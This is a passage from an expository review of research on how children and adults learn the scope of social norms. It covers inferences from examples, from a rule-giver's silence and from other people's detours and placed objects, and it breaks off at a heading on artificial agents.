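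However, a fixed preference for broad rules does not fit the results well. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, an earlier report on the same adults, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) calculated that even a learner who began at 200 to 1 in favour of a broad rule should end up favouring the narrow one if the group was less than a quarter of the island. Most adults did favour the narrow rule. But if we treat the share of adults who chose the broad rule as a degree of belief, they must have started at about 240 to 1 in its favour in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition, and a little over 2 to 1 in the other two. They had no reason to start from such different odds. It seems more likely that people give the size of the group less weight than the calculation does, and that some answered carelessly, since about one in ten said that the rule did not apply to another ribbon-wearer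 from the group in the video.

These results don't contradict those of Roberts and colleagues, because the children had different evidence. A child who hears a general statement about one group, such as "Hibbles eat red berries", and a different one about another group may well think the difference between the groups is what matters. But when a child sees four individuals break a rule, she has to judge for herself whether their group matters. Children encounter both kinds of evidence in ordinary life, so how narrowly they draw norms may depend on how adults talk about groups. Partington and colleagues also caution that people from other cultures might respond differently.

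### From one kind of act to another

In all these experiments, the new case involved the same act as the examples. But people who move to a new place often have to guess about behavior they have not seen there. The Boston study *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* tested whether 99 children aged nine to eleven could do this after a short slideshow about an invented "Neighborhood X".

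Half the children saw slides of eleven considerate scenes. In one, a girl put her cup in the trash, and in another, a woman returned money someone had dropped. The other half saw the same actors in the same places behaving inconsiderately. The girl littered, and the woman kept the money. The children then estimated how many people in Neighborhood X would do each of five things. Three of these had not appeared in the slides: recycling, helping an elderly neighbour with groceries, and keeping a package meant for another household. The children who had seen the inconsiderate scenes expected much worse behaviour than the others did, including on the three acts they had not seen.

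The children's inferences also affected their behaviour. Each child divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child from Neighborhood X, although the slides had shown nothing about sharing money. The median gift was five quarters after the inconsiderate slideshow and six after the considerate one. The same children had earlier given a median of six to a child from their own neighbourhood. When the researchers later asked for help with a code-writing task, how much the children helped was related to what they thought of their own neighbours, but not to what they thought of people in Neighborhood X. What they learned about Neighborhood X therefore seems to have affected only how they treated people from there.

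One quarter is a small difference, and it has other possible explanations. The children may have wanted to punish an inconsiderate neighbourhood, or seen its residents as outsiders. The unpleasant slides also made them sadder, and sadder children gave less, though their expectations about the neighbourhood still predicted their gifts even after controlling for mood. Most of the children were white and well off, and they already gave away about half their money, which left little room for a considerate neighbourhood to make them more generous. The children learned a descriptive norm and adjusted to it, but their own views about which acts are okay did not change.

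The size principle can explain part of the step from litter to packages. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who hears "fep" used for a Labrador, a golden retriever, a poodle and a basset hound should become more confident that it means dogs, because no narrower category covers all four. Similarly, no narrow description such as "people here litter" covers litter, stolen cash and graffiti, but "people here are inconsiderate" does. However, the child can draw this conclusion only if she already has a category that includes both dropping a cup and keeping someone else's package.

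Children may have a category like this very early. In *Generalizing across moral sub-domains* (Gill and Sommerville, 2023), 56 infants aged 14 to 27 months watched a woman struggle to open a box with a toy in it. Another woman either lifted the lid for her or slammed it shut. This second woman then divided six cookies between two people, either three each or five and one. Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect. Those who had seen her help looked at the unequal split for 22.5 seconds on average and at the equal one for 13.5 seconds. Those who had seen her slam the lid looked about equally long at both, as if they no longer expected her to be fair.

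Gill and Sommerville then reversed the order with another 56 infants. After an unequal split, infants looked longer when the woman helped than when she hindered, but after an equal split their looking times did not differ significantly. The overall test of whether the earlier split changed the infants' reactions fell short of significance, so the evidence that infants use fairness to predict helping is weaker than the evidence that they use helping to predict fairness. In both experiments, the infants formed expectations about one person. To infer a norm, they would also have to expect other members of her group to behave similarly.

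### Where the candidate rules come from

In most of this research, the experimenter has already narrowed down the groups a rule might apply to. The islanders came in two named groups, and the only other thing to notice was a ribbon or a hat. Partington and colleagues' model considers just two rules, one for the group and one for everybody. The newcomer in the office has to work out which groups are possible, because the three interns may also have been the youngest people there, the ones who sat near the door, or the ones eating fish.

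She can't use the size principle to decide which rules to consider. A rule banning only these three people from eating at their desks covers three people where the intern rule covers ten, so the evidence favours it by (10/3)³, or about 37 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gives every logically possible set of cases the same prior probability, the best hypothesis is always the one that contains exactly the examples she has seen, so she never generalises. Their model avoids this by considering only categories from a tree of similar objects, which they built from people's judgments of similarity. Its success is good evidence about how people choose among human categories, but it doesn't show how a learner without those categories would generalise.

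One reply is that participants in the island study also stated the rule in their own words. The children gave 198 answers that the researchers could interpret. Of these, 109 applied the rule to everyone and 75 to one group. Only ten restricted it to certain members of a group, the sort of rule the size principle alone would favour. The children evidently considered much the same short list of rules that the model includes. However, they had just answered questions about Hibbles and Glerks with and without ribbons, and the experimenter prompted hesitant children by asking who was allowed to do what. A stricter test would ask for the rule first, on an island where people differed in many ways.

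Another reply is that a learner could form overhypotheses, using earlier rules to work out which kinds of rule are worth considering. That helps someone who has already learned a few rules, but she needs some distinctions before she can form her first overhypothesis. To notice that rules are usually act-based, for example, she must already distinguish between doing something and letting it happen.

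Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), sets out the larger theory behind much of this work, that people acquire the main features of moral rules through general-purpose statistical learning. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, finds the size principle a plausible explanation of why people read rules narrowly, but thinks the theory has more to explain. Many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as leaving debts unpaid or forgetting a birthday, so learners must often infer wide rules. The theory can explain this, because a single complaint about a forgotten birthday rules out a norm that covers only deliberate acts. But the learner has to hear the complaint, and May observes that the evidence in Nichols's account is mainly what parents or society call a violation.

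May also describes people changing the scope of a rule without any new examples of violations. Many heterosexual Americans loved and respected a child, friend or colleague who later came out as gay. They then had to ask how they could accept that person's relationship and reject others like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting gay people in general. The size principle does little to explain this change, which depended on people caring about someone and seeing that other relationships were similar in the way that mattered.

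## What people infer about acts that no rule mentions

Even after the newcomer has worked out whom the lunch rule covers, she will encounter acts that no rule mentions. A notice in the office kitchen bans microwaving fish and leaving dishes in the sink, but doesn't mention toast. She will either make toast or go without, so she has to treat it as allowed or not allowed.

A closure principle gives the same answer for every act that the stated rules leave open. Stegall and colleagues discuss two: natural liberty, which permits whatever is not forbidden, and residual prohibition, which forbids whatever is not permitted. People use both with little thought. A swimmer who reads "No running, no diving" at a pool assumes she may float on her back, and a hospital visitor whose badge lists two wards assumes he may not enter a third.

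Neither conclusion follows from the rules by logic. The pool could forbid floating as well, and the third ward could be open to everyone.

### What a teacher's silence is worth

One explanation is that people consider why the rule-giver mentioned some acts and not others. Suppose a farm has three barns, and an older mouse tells a young one that the red and yellow barns are forbidden. If all three were forbidden and she named two at random, she would name this pair one time in three. If only the red and yellow barns were forbidden, she would name them every time. She is therefore three times as likely to leave out the green barn if it is allowed, so her silence is evidence that it is.

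This arithmetic follows the size principle, and it gives the opposite result for permissions. Suppose the older mouse says that the red and yellow barns are allowed. If all three barns were allowed, she would name this pair one time in three, and if only these two were, she would name it every time. Her silence about the green barn is therefore evidence that it is forbidden, again by 3 to 1. A learner who reasons like this can arrive at either closure principle without an innate preference for one of them.

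A teacher who wants to help will not pick at random, though. Pedagogical sampling is the assumption that a teacher chose the examples or rules to be as informative as possible. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, built a mathematical model of it. Their teacher chooses the examples that will do most to make the learner believe the truth, and their learner works out what the truth is, knowing that the teacher chose in this way. For a hypothesis h and the teacher's examples d, the model reads:

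P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The upper line is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice supplying the likelihood. The lower line makes that choice depend on what the learner will conclude. Since each line depends on the other, we can solve them in rounds.

The older mouse can name either two forbidden barns or all three. If all three are forbidden and she picks at random among the true lists, she has four to choose from: three pairs and the full list. She would then give the red-and-yellow list one time in four, but she would always give it if only the green barn were allowed, so her silence about the green barn favours its being allowed by 4 to 1. A young mouse who began undecided would now think it 20% likely that the green barn was forbidden too, while the full list would have made him certain. If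 she instead picks lists in proportion to how confident they would make him of the truth, then when all three barns are forbidden she uses the full list five times as often as any one pair. She gives the red-and-yellow list only one time in eight, and the odds rise to 8 to 1. If he expects her to choose this way and she takes that into account, the odds rise to 12 to 1, and each further round of such reasoning adds another four. A learner who fully trusts the teacher can treat the list as complete.

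Shafto and his co-authors tested the model with "teaching games". In one part, people who knew a concept chose examples to teach it. In the other, people had to infer a concept from examples a teacher had chosen. The model fitted the results well for three kinds of concept, none of which was a norm.

### Children who stop looking

Young children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave 85 children aged four and five a toy made of coloured plastic pipes. It had four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes, and a third tube contained mirrors that showed the child her face reversed.

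In the taught condition, an adult said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and pulled the squeaking tube twice. In the interrupted condition, she gave the same demonstration but then said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down. In the naive condition, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. In the baseline condition, she only looked at the toy. Each child then played alone for as long as they liked.

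| What the adult did | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Found it by accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Demonstrated nothing | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Children who had been taught spent less time on the toy, tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. As Bonawitz and her co-authors explain it, a teacher who knows everything a toy does and is free to show it all would do so, so if she shows only the squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. An adult who has just come across the toy, or who has to rush off, gives children no such reason to stop looking.

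The children may instead have taken the squeak to be the proper way to play, much as some three-year-olds took an odd way of pushing a snail shell to be the right one. But children whose teacher was interrupted had seen the same demonstration, with the same words, and they tried more things, which favours the explanation based on silence. The support is limited because the researchers tested the taught group against the other three groups combined, not against the interrupted group alone.

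A second experiment, with 64 children, varied whom the adult taught. Children who overheard her teach another child explored little, finding an average of 0.75 other functions, compared with 0.50 when she taught them directly. Those who overheard her teach their own parent found 1.31. What a good teacher leaves out depends on what the pupil already knows, and children can assume that another child, but not an adult, knows about as much as they do. The children may also have paid less attention to a lesson for their parent, though they learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

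The same caution applies to rules. If a newcomer overhears a manager briefing an employee who has worked in the office for ten years, the newcomer should conclude very little from what the manager leaves out, because the employee will already know most of it.

### From toys to rules

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, tested whether adults reason about rules as pedagogical sampling predicts. Across several experiments, people who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that acts no rule mentioned were allowed (natural liberty), while people who had learned permissions tended to infer that such acts were forbidden (residual prohibition). In an earlier set of experiments by Nichols and Gaus, some participants gave reasons that fit the model. One assumed that if the green barn were off limits, there would have been a rule against it. Another reasoned the same way but added that there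 was no way to know for certain.

That earlier work also suggests that one of the two inferences is easier than the other. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reports two initial experiments, with 114 and 49 people, in which only the participants taught prohibitions gave answers that differed reliably from chance. In a later experiment with 93 people, participants taught prohibitions and those taught permissions gave very different answers. A third group learned both kinds of rule, and its answers were much closer to those of the prohibition group.

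People may start out expecting that they are free to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they begin with odds of 3 to 1 that an unmentioned act is allowed, and that a prohibition triples those odds while a permission divides them by three. A prohibition would then bring the odds to 9 to 1, and a permission would bring them to even, which looks like chance in an experiment. One rule of each kind would cancel out and leave the odds at 3 to 1, so people would still think the act was probably allowed. A starting expectation like this would account for both the weak early results with permissions and the results with mixed rules. The experiments don't show why people would have it, but it may come from living in a society where most written rules are prohibitions.

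Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to infer that an unmentioned act was allowed when it could do harm. One possible explanation is that people think harmful acts are likely to be forbidden before they hear any rules. If someone starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a barn full of rat poison is off limits, and the rules' silence is 3 to 1 evidence that it is allowed, the odds are still 3 to 1 that it is off limits. Another possible explanation is that people think a teacher would not bother to forbid what everyone knows to avoid. In that case the silence is weaker evidence than 3 to 1, and for something as obviously wrong as pushing another mouse into a well, it may be no evidence at all.

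Philosophers disagree about which principle morality ought to contain, regardless of which one people actually use. Gaus and Nichols argue for natural liberty because people in open, changing societies constantly meet new circumstances and need to be free to try things out. They report that critics such as the philosopher Rainer Forst object that natural liberty presumes freedom of action but requires arguments for equality and justice. The effect of harm suggests that ordinary people accept natural liberty with an exception for harmful acts, though they still need a way to recognise which new acts are harmful.

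### How the inference develops

Stegall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 adults and extended it to children. The adults read about mice on a farm with four barns, where the rule book has only two rules. Half were told that the rules allow mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half were told that the rules forbid it. All the adults then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, which neither rule mentioned. The average rating was 1.93 after permissions and 5.74 after prohibitions.

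Telling people that the book has only two rules nearly gives away the answer in the prohibition condition, since neither rule forbids the green barn. The answers after permissions are more informative. Those rules don't forbid any barn, yet most adults thought the green one was off limits. They seem to have asked themselves why anyone would write down that mice may visit the red barn if mice could go anywhere.

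The researchers told 103 children aged four to six a simpler version, using "okay", "not okay" and "have to". They also added a condition in which the two rules were obligations, for children and for another 40 adults. The table gives the results for all three kinds of rule.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' rating of the green barn (6 = permissible) | Children's answers about the green barn |
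|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 23 of 34 said it was not okay |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 25 of 35 said it was okay |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 23 of 33 said it was not okay |

After learning either permissions or prohibitions, the children as a group leaned the same way as the adults, but less strongly, and the result for permissions fell just short of statistical significance. After prohibitions, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that Marky could go into the green barn. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a journal paper on the same questions with 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six, puts this change at about age five. Before that age, children who learned that some acts were forbidden tended to treat the unmentioned act as forbidden too.

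Generalising from examples can't fully explain the children's answers. A four-year-old who hears that two barns are not okay may conclude that barns in general are not okay, but a child who generalised in the same way from two permitted barns would think the green one was okay, and most children did not. Some of the youngest may just answer "no" about anything the rules leave out, which would look like residual prohibition even if they had never thought about what the teacher chose to say. The evidence that children reason from the rule-giver's choices is therefore better for five- and six-year-olds, whose answers depended on which rules they had heard.

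### When the rule is something one must do

A request for coffee tells the colleague to do something, rather than listing what she may or may not do, so its closest match in these experiments is an obligation rule. Obligation rules also produced the least clear answers. Adults who learned that mice must visit the red and yellow barns rated the permissibility of visiting the green barn, which the rule didn't mention, at 4.02 on average, not reliably above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. When asked how forbidden it was, they gave an average of 2.68, reliably below the midpoint. So they leaned towards thinking the green barn was allowed, but much less than people who had learned prohibitions.

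The average rating was near the middle, but the spread of the answers suggests that people disagreed, not that everyone was unsure. The standard deviation of the permissibility ratings was 2.27, and the largest possible with that average is about 2.5, so many of the 40 adults must have chosen numbers close to 1 or 6. If all of them had chosen 1 or 6, about 24 would have called the green barn permissible and 16 would have said it was not.

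The split makes sense because there are two natural ways to read an obligation. Gaus and Nichols treat a requirement to do something as a prohibition on failing to do it. Someone who reads "Mice must visit the red barn" this way has learned a prohibition and should infer liberty, meaning that Marky may go where he likes once he has visited the red barn. But an obligation to do something also implies permission to do it. Someone who takes the rules as a list of the places where mice are supposed to be has learned something closer to a permission, and should infer that the green barn is off limits because it is not on the list. Pedagogical sampling does not determine which reading is right, so the listener has to decide what the rule-giver was trying to convey.

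Most of the children took the restrictive view. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children are strict about norms in general, or that they confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. The children may also have reasoned practically that a mouse who has to be in the red barn and the yellow barn might not get there if he goes to the green one. The figures come from an interim sample, since the researchers had planned to test 120 children. Only 33 were in the obligation condition, so a few different answers would have made the result inconclusive. The later paper's main contrast between children and adults concerns prohibitions, so the difference over obligations needs more evidence. Stegall and colleagues also point out that this difference may depend on where people live, because American adults place a high value on choosing for themselves.

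People who had learned rules about two barns seldom thought Marky had a duty to visit a third. Adults' average ratings for this duty were between 1.32 and 2.36 out of 6, whichever rules they had learned, and most children said he did not have to go.

### What this means for fetching a coffee

If the colleague applied natural liberty only to the words "fetch me a coffee", she could take a full cup from a stranger's table, because the request does not forbid it. If she applied residual prohibition, she could not fetch the coffee at all, because the request does not mention walking to the machine, pressing its buttons or taking a cup from the cupboard.

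Adding that a request permits whatever is necessary to carry it out only partly fixes the principle. The colleague may then leave her chair, but it doesn't determine how she should get the coffee. Neither buying a cup nor stealing one is strictly necessary, since she could do the other. The revised principle would also forbid her to say hello to a friend on the stairs, which no sensible person would mind.

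It works better to apply natural liberty to all the norms the colleague already knows, with the request as a small addition. She may then greet her friend, take the lift or the stairs, and choose the shorter of two queues, because no norm she knows forbids any of this. She still may not take the stranger's cup, because a norm against theft was in force before the request. But the closure principle then covers only the acts her norms leave open. It plays no part in ruling out theft, and she must have learned the norms themselves in some other way.

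Knowing all the written rules isn't enough either. Gaus and Nichols recall a one-day cricket match in February 1981 in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible for the batsman to hit a six. Officials ruled that the rules at the time allowed this, so Chappell had applied natural liberty correctly to the rule book. But he had broken an unwritten norm, and the resulting uproar drew in the Australian prime minister and damaged Chappell's reputation for the rest of his career.

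The colleague can't treat her boss's silence about theft as evidence, either. The older mouse's silence about the green barn was informative because she was listing the barns that mice must avoid and would have included the green barn if it were forbidden. Someone who asks for coffee isn't listing forbidden acts and would leave out theft whether or not he minded it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the colleague can't learn anything about his view of theft from his silence. The children whose teacher broke off halfway made a similar allowance when they kept exploring the toy.

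A request sometimes names some of the things that are ruled out. If the boss says, "Fetch me a coffee, but don't go to the place on the corner", the colleague can reasonably infer that the other cafés nearby are acceptable, because he would probably have mentioned them too if they weren't. She would be foolish to infer that he also approves of stealing from them. Any learner that can handle probabilities could do the arithmetic behind the inference about cafés. To see that the inference doesn't extend to stealing, the learner must also recognise that the boss was talking about where to buy the coffee and assumed she would pay.

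## How people infer prohibitions from the way others pursue their goals

The colleague on the coffee errand has to learn many of her norms by watching other people. Prohibitions are hard to learn this way because obeying one means not doing something, and at any moment there are countless things that nobody is doing. In the courtyard outside the office, for example, nobody is walking on the lawn or juggling. She has reason to suspect a rule about the lawn only if she can see that people are going out of their way to avoid it, and she has no such evidence of a rule against juggling.

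### Why a detour needs a reason

Inverse planning is reasoning back from an action to the goals, costs and constraints that would make it sensible. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people do this from infancy by assuming that others choose the plan with the highest utility, meaning expected reward minus expected cost. Economists have shown that people often don't choose this way, but a rough theory of how others choose can still be useful in everyday life.

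For a plan π with reward R and cost C, a simplified form of the model reads:

U(π) = R(π) − C(π)

P(π) ∝ exp(U(π) / κ)

The second line gives the chance that someone picks the plan. The number κ measures how noisy people's choices are. If κ is small, they nearly always pick the best plan, and if it is large, they choose almost at random. An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs that probably led to what someone did.

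The theory also implies that when someone passes up a large reward, the cost of getting it was probably high. When office workers walk past a plate of cake at lunchtime, the cake is attractive and within reach, so there must be a cost that an observer can't see. The cake may be for somebody's leaving party, for example.

Five-year-olds can already infer a hidden obstacle this way. In an experiment by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, children tended to pick the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

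That obstacle was physical and affected only one puppet. To infer a norm, a child would have to think of a cost that comes from other people's disapproval and applies to everyone. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues leave such cases aside, remarking that it is unclear how anyone could assign a cost to breaking a norm without knowing the norm.

### Two strangers and a lawn

A newcomer can consider how well a possible norm explains what people do. Suppose the courtyard lawn lies on the shortest path to the café. Crossing it takes 20 seconds, and walking round it takes 34. The newcomer thinks there is a 0.3 chance of a rule against crossing. Then she sees two strangers, one after the other, walk round.

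If there is a rule, each stranger walks round with probability 0.9. If there is none, the probability is 0.2, since a few people prefer paths or aren't in a hurry. The model gives these figures if κ is worth 10 seconds of walking and breaking the rule feels as bad as walking for another 36 seconds. The probability of a rule is then:

(0.3 × 0.9²) / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.243 / 0.271 ≈ 0.90

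The first stranger who walks round raises the probability that a rule exists from 0.3 to 0.66, and the second raises it to 0.90. If a third stranger then cuts straight across, the probability falls to 0.52, because crossing is eight times as likely without a rule as with one. Longer detours are stronger evidence of a rule. If walking round took 50 seconds, a single stranger who did so would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.85.

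Now suppose it rained all night and the lawn is deep mud. People would walk round it with probability 0.9 whether or not there was a rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the newcomer's probability of a rule returns to 0.3. She may not be able to see whether the ground is muddy from the far side of the courtyard. If she gives mud a probability of 0.5, the two detours raise the probability of a rule only to 0.45.

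Watching more people would hardly help her. Even after a hundred detours, the probability would be only 0.46. A large number of walkers rules out personal quirks, because they would be unlikely to all share the same one. But mud affects everyone, just as a rule does. She would learn more by coming back on a dry afternoon, or by noticing that people cut across when they think nobody is looking.

Children also consider alternative explanations for what they see. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a study in which infants watched an adult switch on a toy with her head. The infants were more likely to copy her if her hands had been free than if they had been occupied, which would explain why she used her head. *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* reports a similar result with 52 children aged seven to nine, who judged whether someone had copied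 a design. They were less likely to infer copying from two identical designs if the design was efficient, because two people might well choose an efficient design independently. Neither study was about prohibitions, but a child needs the same kind of reasoning to see that people walking round a muddy lawn are poor evidence of a rule, since they may just be avoiding the mud.

### Telling a norm from a desire

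The strangers might also be using the path because they like it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, built a model around the difference between these explanations. A norm applies to everyone in a setting, whereas each person has their own desires. An observer can therefore combine evidence about a norm from several people, but must infer each person's desires separately.

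Tan and Ong tested the model online with 200 Americans, using two short stories. In the first, which involves a possible obligation, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a place to return trays, but leaves the tray on the table. Casey has been watching and can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, which involves a possible prohibition, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street, and Darcy can either ask Avery to pick it up or walk on.

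For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm was, and how likely each character was to want the tray returned or the paper dropped. Others estimated what the characters would do given a certain desire, a norm, or both. Tan and Ong combined these estimates to predict what people should conclude after seeing the characters act, then compared the predictions with what a separate group concluded.

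People thought the norm less likely if Bailey left the tray, but more likely again if Casey objected. People's judgments followed the same pattern in the litter story, so they were combining evidence from two characters in different roles. The table shows the correlation between people's conclusions and those of several versions of the model, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Version of the model | Tray | Litter |
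|---|---|---|
| Norms affect actions directly and also change desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but leave desires alone | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first version, which fits best on average, but in the tray story a model with no norms did just as well. Each story also had only eight conclusions of this kind, four about the norm and four about desires, so small differences between high correlations mean little.

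The separate estimates are better evidence that people distinguish norms from desires. Participants thought that someone who didn't want to return a tray would be more likely to return it if there was a norm. They also thought that a norm would change what people wanted. An observer can therefore recognise a norm most easily when people do something they would rather not do. This may be why the first version did best with litter, since, as Tan and Ong suggest, prohibitions tend to go against what people want.

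The study provides less evidence about how people discover a norm. Participants read a statement of the possible norm, such as "People should return their trays after eating", and many were sure it existed before Bailey acted, so their confidence could fall much more than it could rise. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a setting so unfamiliar that people have no idea what the norms are.

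Each story also had only one person who could follow the norm, so the study did not test how people interpret a desire that many people share. Suppose 60% of diners would return their trays anyway, and a norm would raise this to 95%. Ten out of ten diners returning their trays would then be about 100 times as likely with the norm as without it. With toothbrushing, the figures might be 95% without a norm and 97% with one, so ten out of ten people brushing their teeth would be only 1.2 times as likely with the norm. To infer a norm from what people do, the observer therefore has to know how common the desire is. A visitor who doesn't know whether the locals enjoy walking round lawns has the same problem as with the mud.

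Children may not always make this allowance. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues, in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, studied 234 American children aged six to nine. Hearing that a behaviour was common or uncommon influenced the children's beliefs about what people should do.

### Obstacles that barely obstruct

People sometimes arrange objects so that others will infer a prohibition. In South Boston, residents who have shovelled snow from a parking space put a chair in it. Any driver could move the chair, so the effort of moving it doesn't explain why drivers park elsewhere. People do something similar when they leave a hat on a seat or string a rope a few inches above the grass.

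Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Inferring the social meaning of objects*, proposed that people understand such objects by combining common-sense physics with reasoning about other minds. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, gives the full model and experiments. In the model, one person places objects in a scene, and a second person, who never meets the first, arrives later and decides where to go.

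If the second person takes the objects for part of the landscape, she considers only how hard they are to get past. To keep her out, the first person has to pile up so many that passing isn't worth the effort. But she may wonder why someone went to the trouble of putting an object there. It makes one route slightly harder, so that person probably wants her to take another. In simplified form, her utility for an action a is then:

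U(a) = R(a) − C(a) + φ × P(the other person wants a)

The number φ represents how much she cares about doing what the other person wants. If φ is high enough, she will turn away at a single boulder, but if it is zero, she treats the boulder only as an obstacle.

Lopez-Brau first tested the model with 80 Americans, who looked at 27 maps of farms. On each map, a farmer had put one, two or three boulders in front of her pomegranates to keep hikers away. Participants judged how much the farmer thought hikers liked pomegranates. Half were told that the hikers would know she had placed the boulders, and they also judged how cooperative she expected hikers to be. When there was one boulder, this group tended to conclude that she trusted hikers to take the hint. When there were three, they thought she expected hikers to want the fruit badly and care less about her wishes.

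The model's predictions correlated with these judgments at 0.97, and at 0.98 in a replication. The correlation fell to 0.29 for a version of the model that ignored the effort of getting past the boulders, and to 0.91 for one that ignored the farmer's effort in placing them. However, participants knew from the start that the farmer wanted to protect her pomegranates, so they were reasoning about a prohibition they already knew about.

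Further experiments tested whether people infer the prohibition itself. Participants saw pictures of doors with an everyday object either in the doorway, where it was easy to get past, or beside the door. The objects included a plant, a pile of books and a fishbowl hanging from the door frame. In one experiment, when asked at which door someone was trying to tell them something, 72.5% of 80 Americans picked the one with the object in the doorway. The table shows how many people in three other experiments thought they should stay out.

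| Objects and participants | Object in the doorway | Object beside the door |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 160 Americans | 87.5% | 60% |
| Everyday objects, 133 Tsimane' adults | 86% | 30% |
| Traffic cones and similar barriers, 60 Americans | 100% | 93% |

The Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, also inferred that they should stay out when the object was slightly in the way. The gap between 60% and 30% in the last column probably comes from differences in the questions rather than culture. The Americans were leaving an office building by one of two exits and had to say whether someone wanted them to use the door with the object or avoid it. The Tsimane' imagined visiting a friend, and most people would expect to be welcome in a friend's house.

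The Tsimane' result makes it less likely that the inference depends on growing up among traffic cones and airport barriers, but it doesn't rule out local conventions. Although interpreters confirmed that the Tsimane' don't normally use these objects as signals, the objects were familiar, and people may know of similar signals. Lopez-Brau, for example, describes a shop in Bolivia where a wooden pole and two small benches show that the owner is unavailable.

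Lopez-Brau had people rate how unusual each arrangement looked. Whether the object was in the way still mattered after controlling for these ratings, which suggests that people weren't simply treating anything odd near a door as a sign to keep out. How people read a mark depends on what someone would sensibly use it for. In research Lopez-Brau cites, people marked one of three cups with a sticker, using it to mean "choose this one" when one cup was the right choice and "avoid this one" when one cup was to be avoided.

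Where the cones and barriers stood made little difference, presumably because people already knew what they meant. Another experiment with 160 Americans suggests how an object could acquire such a meaning. On the first trial, 66% thought they should avoid a door with an everyday object in the way, fewer than the 87.5% who had said so before. The researchers told everyone that their answer was correct. Participants then saw an unobstructed door with a picture on it. If the picture showed the same object, 67.5% thought they should avoid the door, compared with 44% if it showed a different one.

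A single chair in a parking space shows what one person wants. It becomes part of a norm when people on the street generally respect such chairs and disapprove of drivers who move them. The model explains how a stranger could understand the first chair, but whether she leaves the space free depends on φ, which the model doesn't explain.

### Working out a rule with a partner

Sometimes no norm exists yet, and people have to settle on one as they go. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, studied this with a game in which two players pass each other in a corridor three squares wide. The players have to reach each other's starting squares at the same moment, and they collide if they try to pass in the same row.

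Suppose one player has just passed along the middle row and the other along the top. A player who only predicts her partner's next move and picks a good response has two equally good options. The first player can use the middle or bottom row, and the second can use the top or bottom. If both choose at random, they collide in the bottom row a quarter of the time and pass in a new combination of rows half the time.

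Alternatively, each player can ask what rule the two of them seem to be following. Ho and colleagues model this as inverse planning applied to the pair. In their model, the norm is an extra reward that both players get for being in certain positions, and each player infers from past rounds which positions those are. Players who reason this way should stick with a combination once it has worked.

Twenty-five pairs played 20 rounds each, and the analysis covered 23 of the pairs. Players changed rows in only 14% of rounds, about as often as the norm-learning model predicts and much less often than the other model predicts. They collided somewhat more than the norm-learning model predicts. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation for the result, which is that players with two equally good options may just repeat their last choice without thinking of a rule.

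In a second experiment, 45 pairs learned to pass in one courtyard and then moved to another with a different layout. They tended to carry their strategies over, which requires some idea of what the strategy was. This could be ambiguous, because a player who had passed above her partner might also have been above her goal or above the entrance in the wall. The choices of the 42 pairs analysed fitted a mixture of 79% positions relative to the goal, 21% relative to the entrances, and none relative to the partner.

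Players also have to agree on what would make a good rule. In Yu and Thompson (2024), *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, pairs of strangers chose parking spaces 12 times without talking to each other. In one condition, they would pay 10 each if they took the two orange spaces. If they took the two purple spaces, one would pay 1 and the other 13, so taking turns would lower the average to 7 each. The most common arrangement was still to stay on orange. Yu and Thompson explain this as a balance between total cost, fairness and simplicity, and their model predicted people's norms better than versions without fairness or simplicity. Such shared preferences reduce the number of rules each player has to consider.

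### Artificial agents that learn by watching

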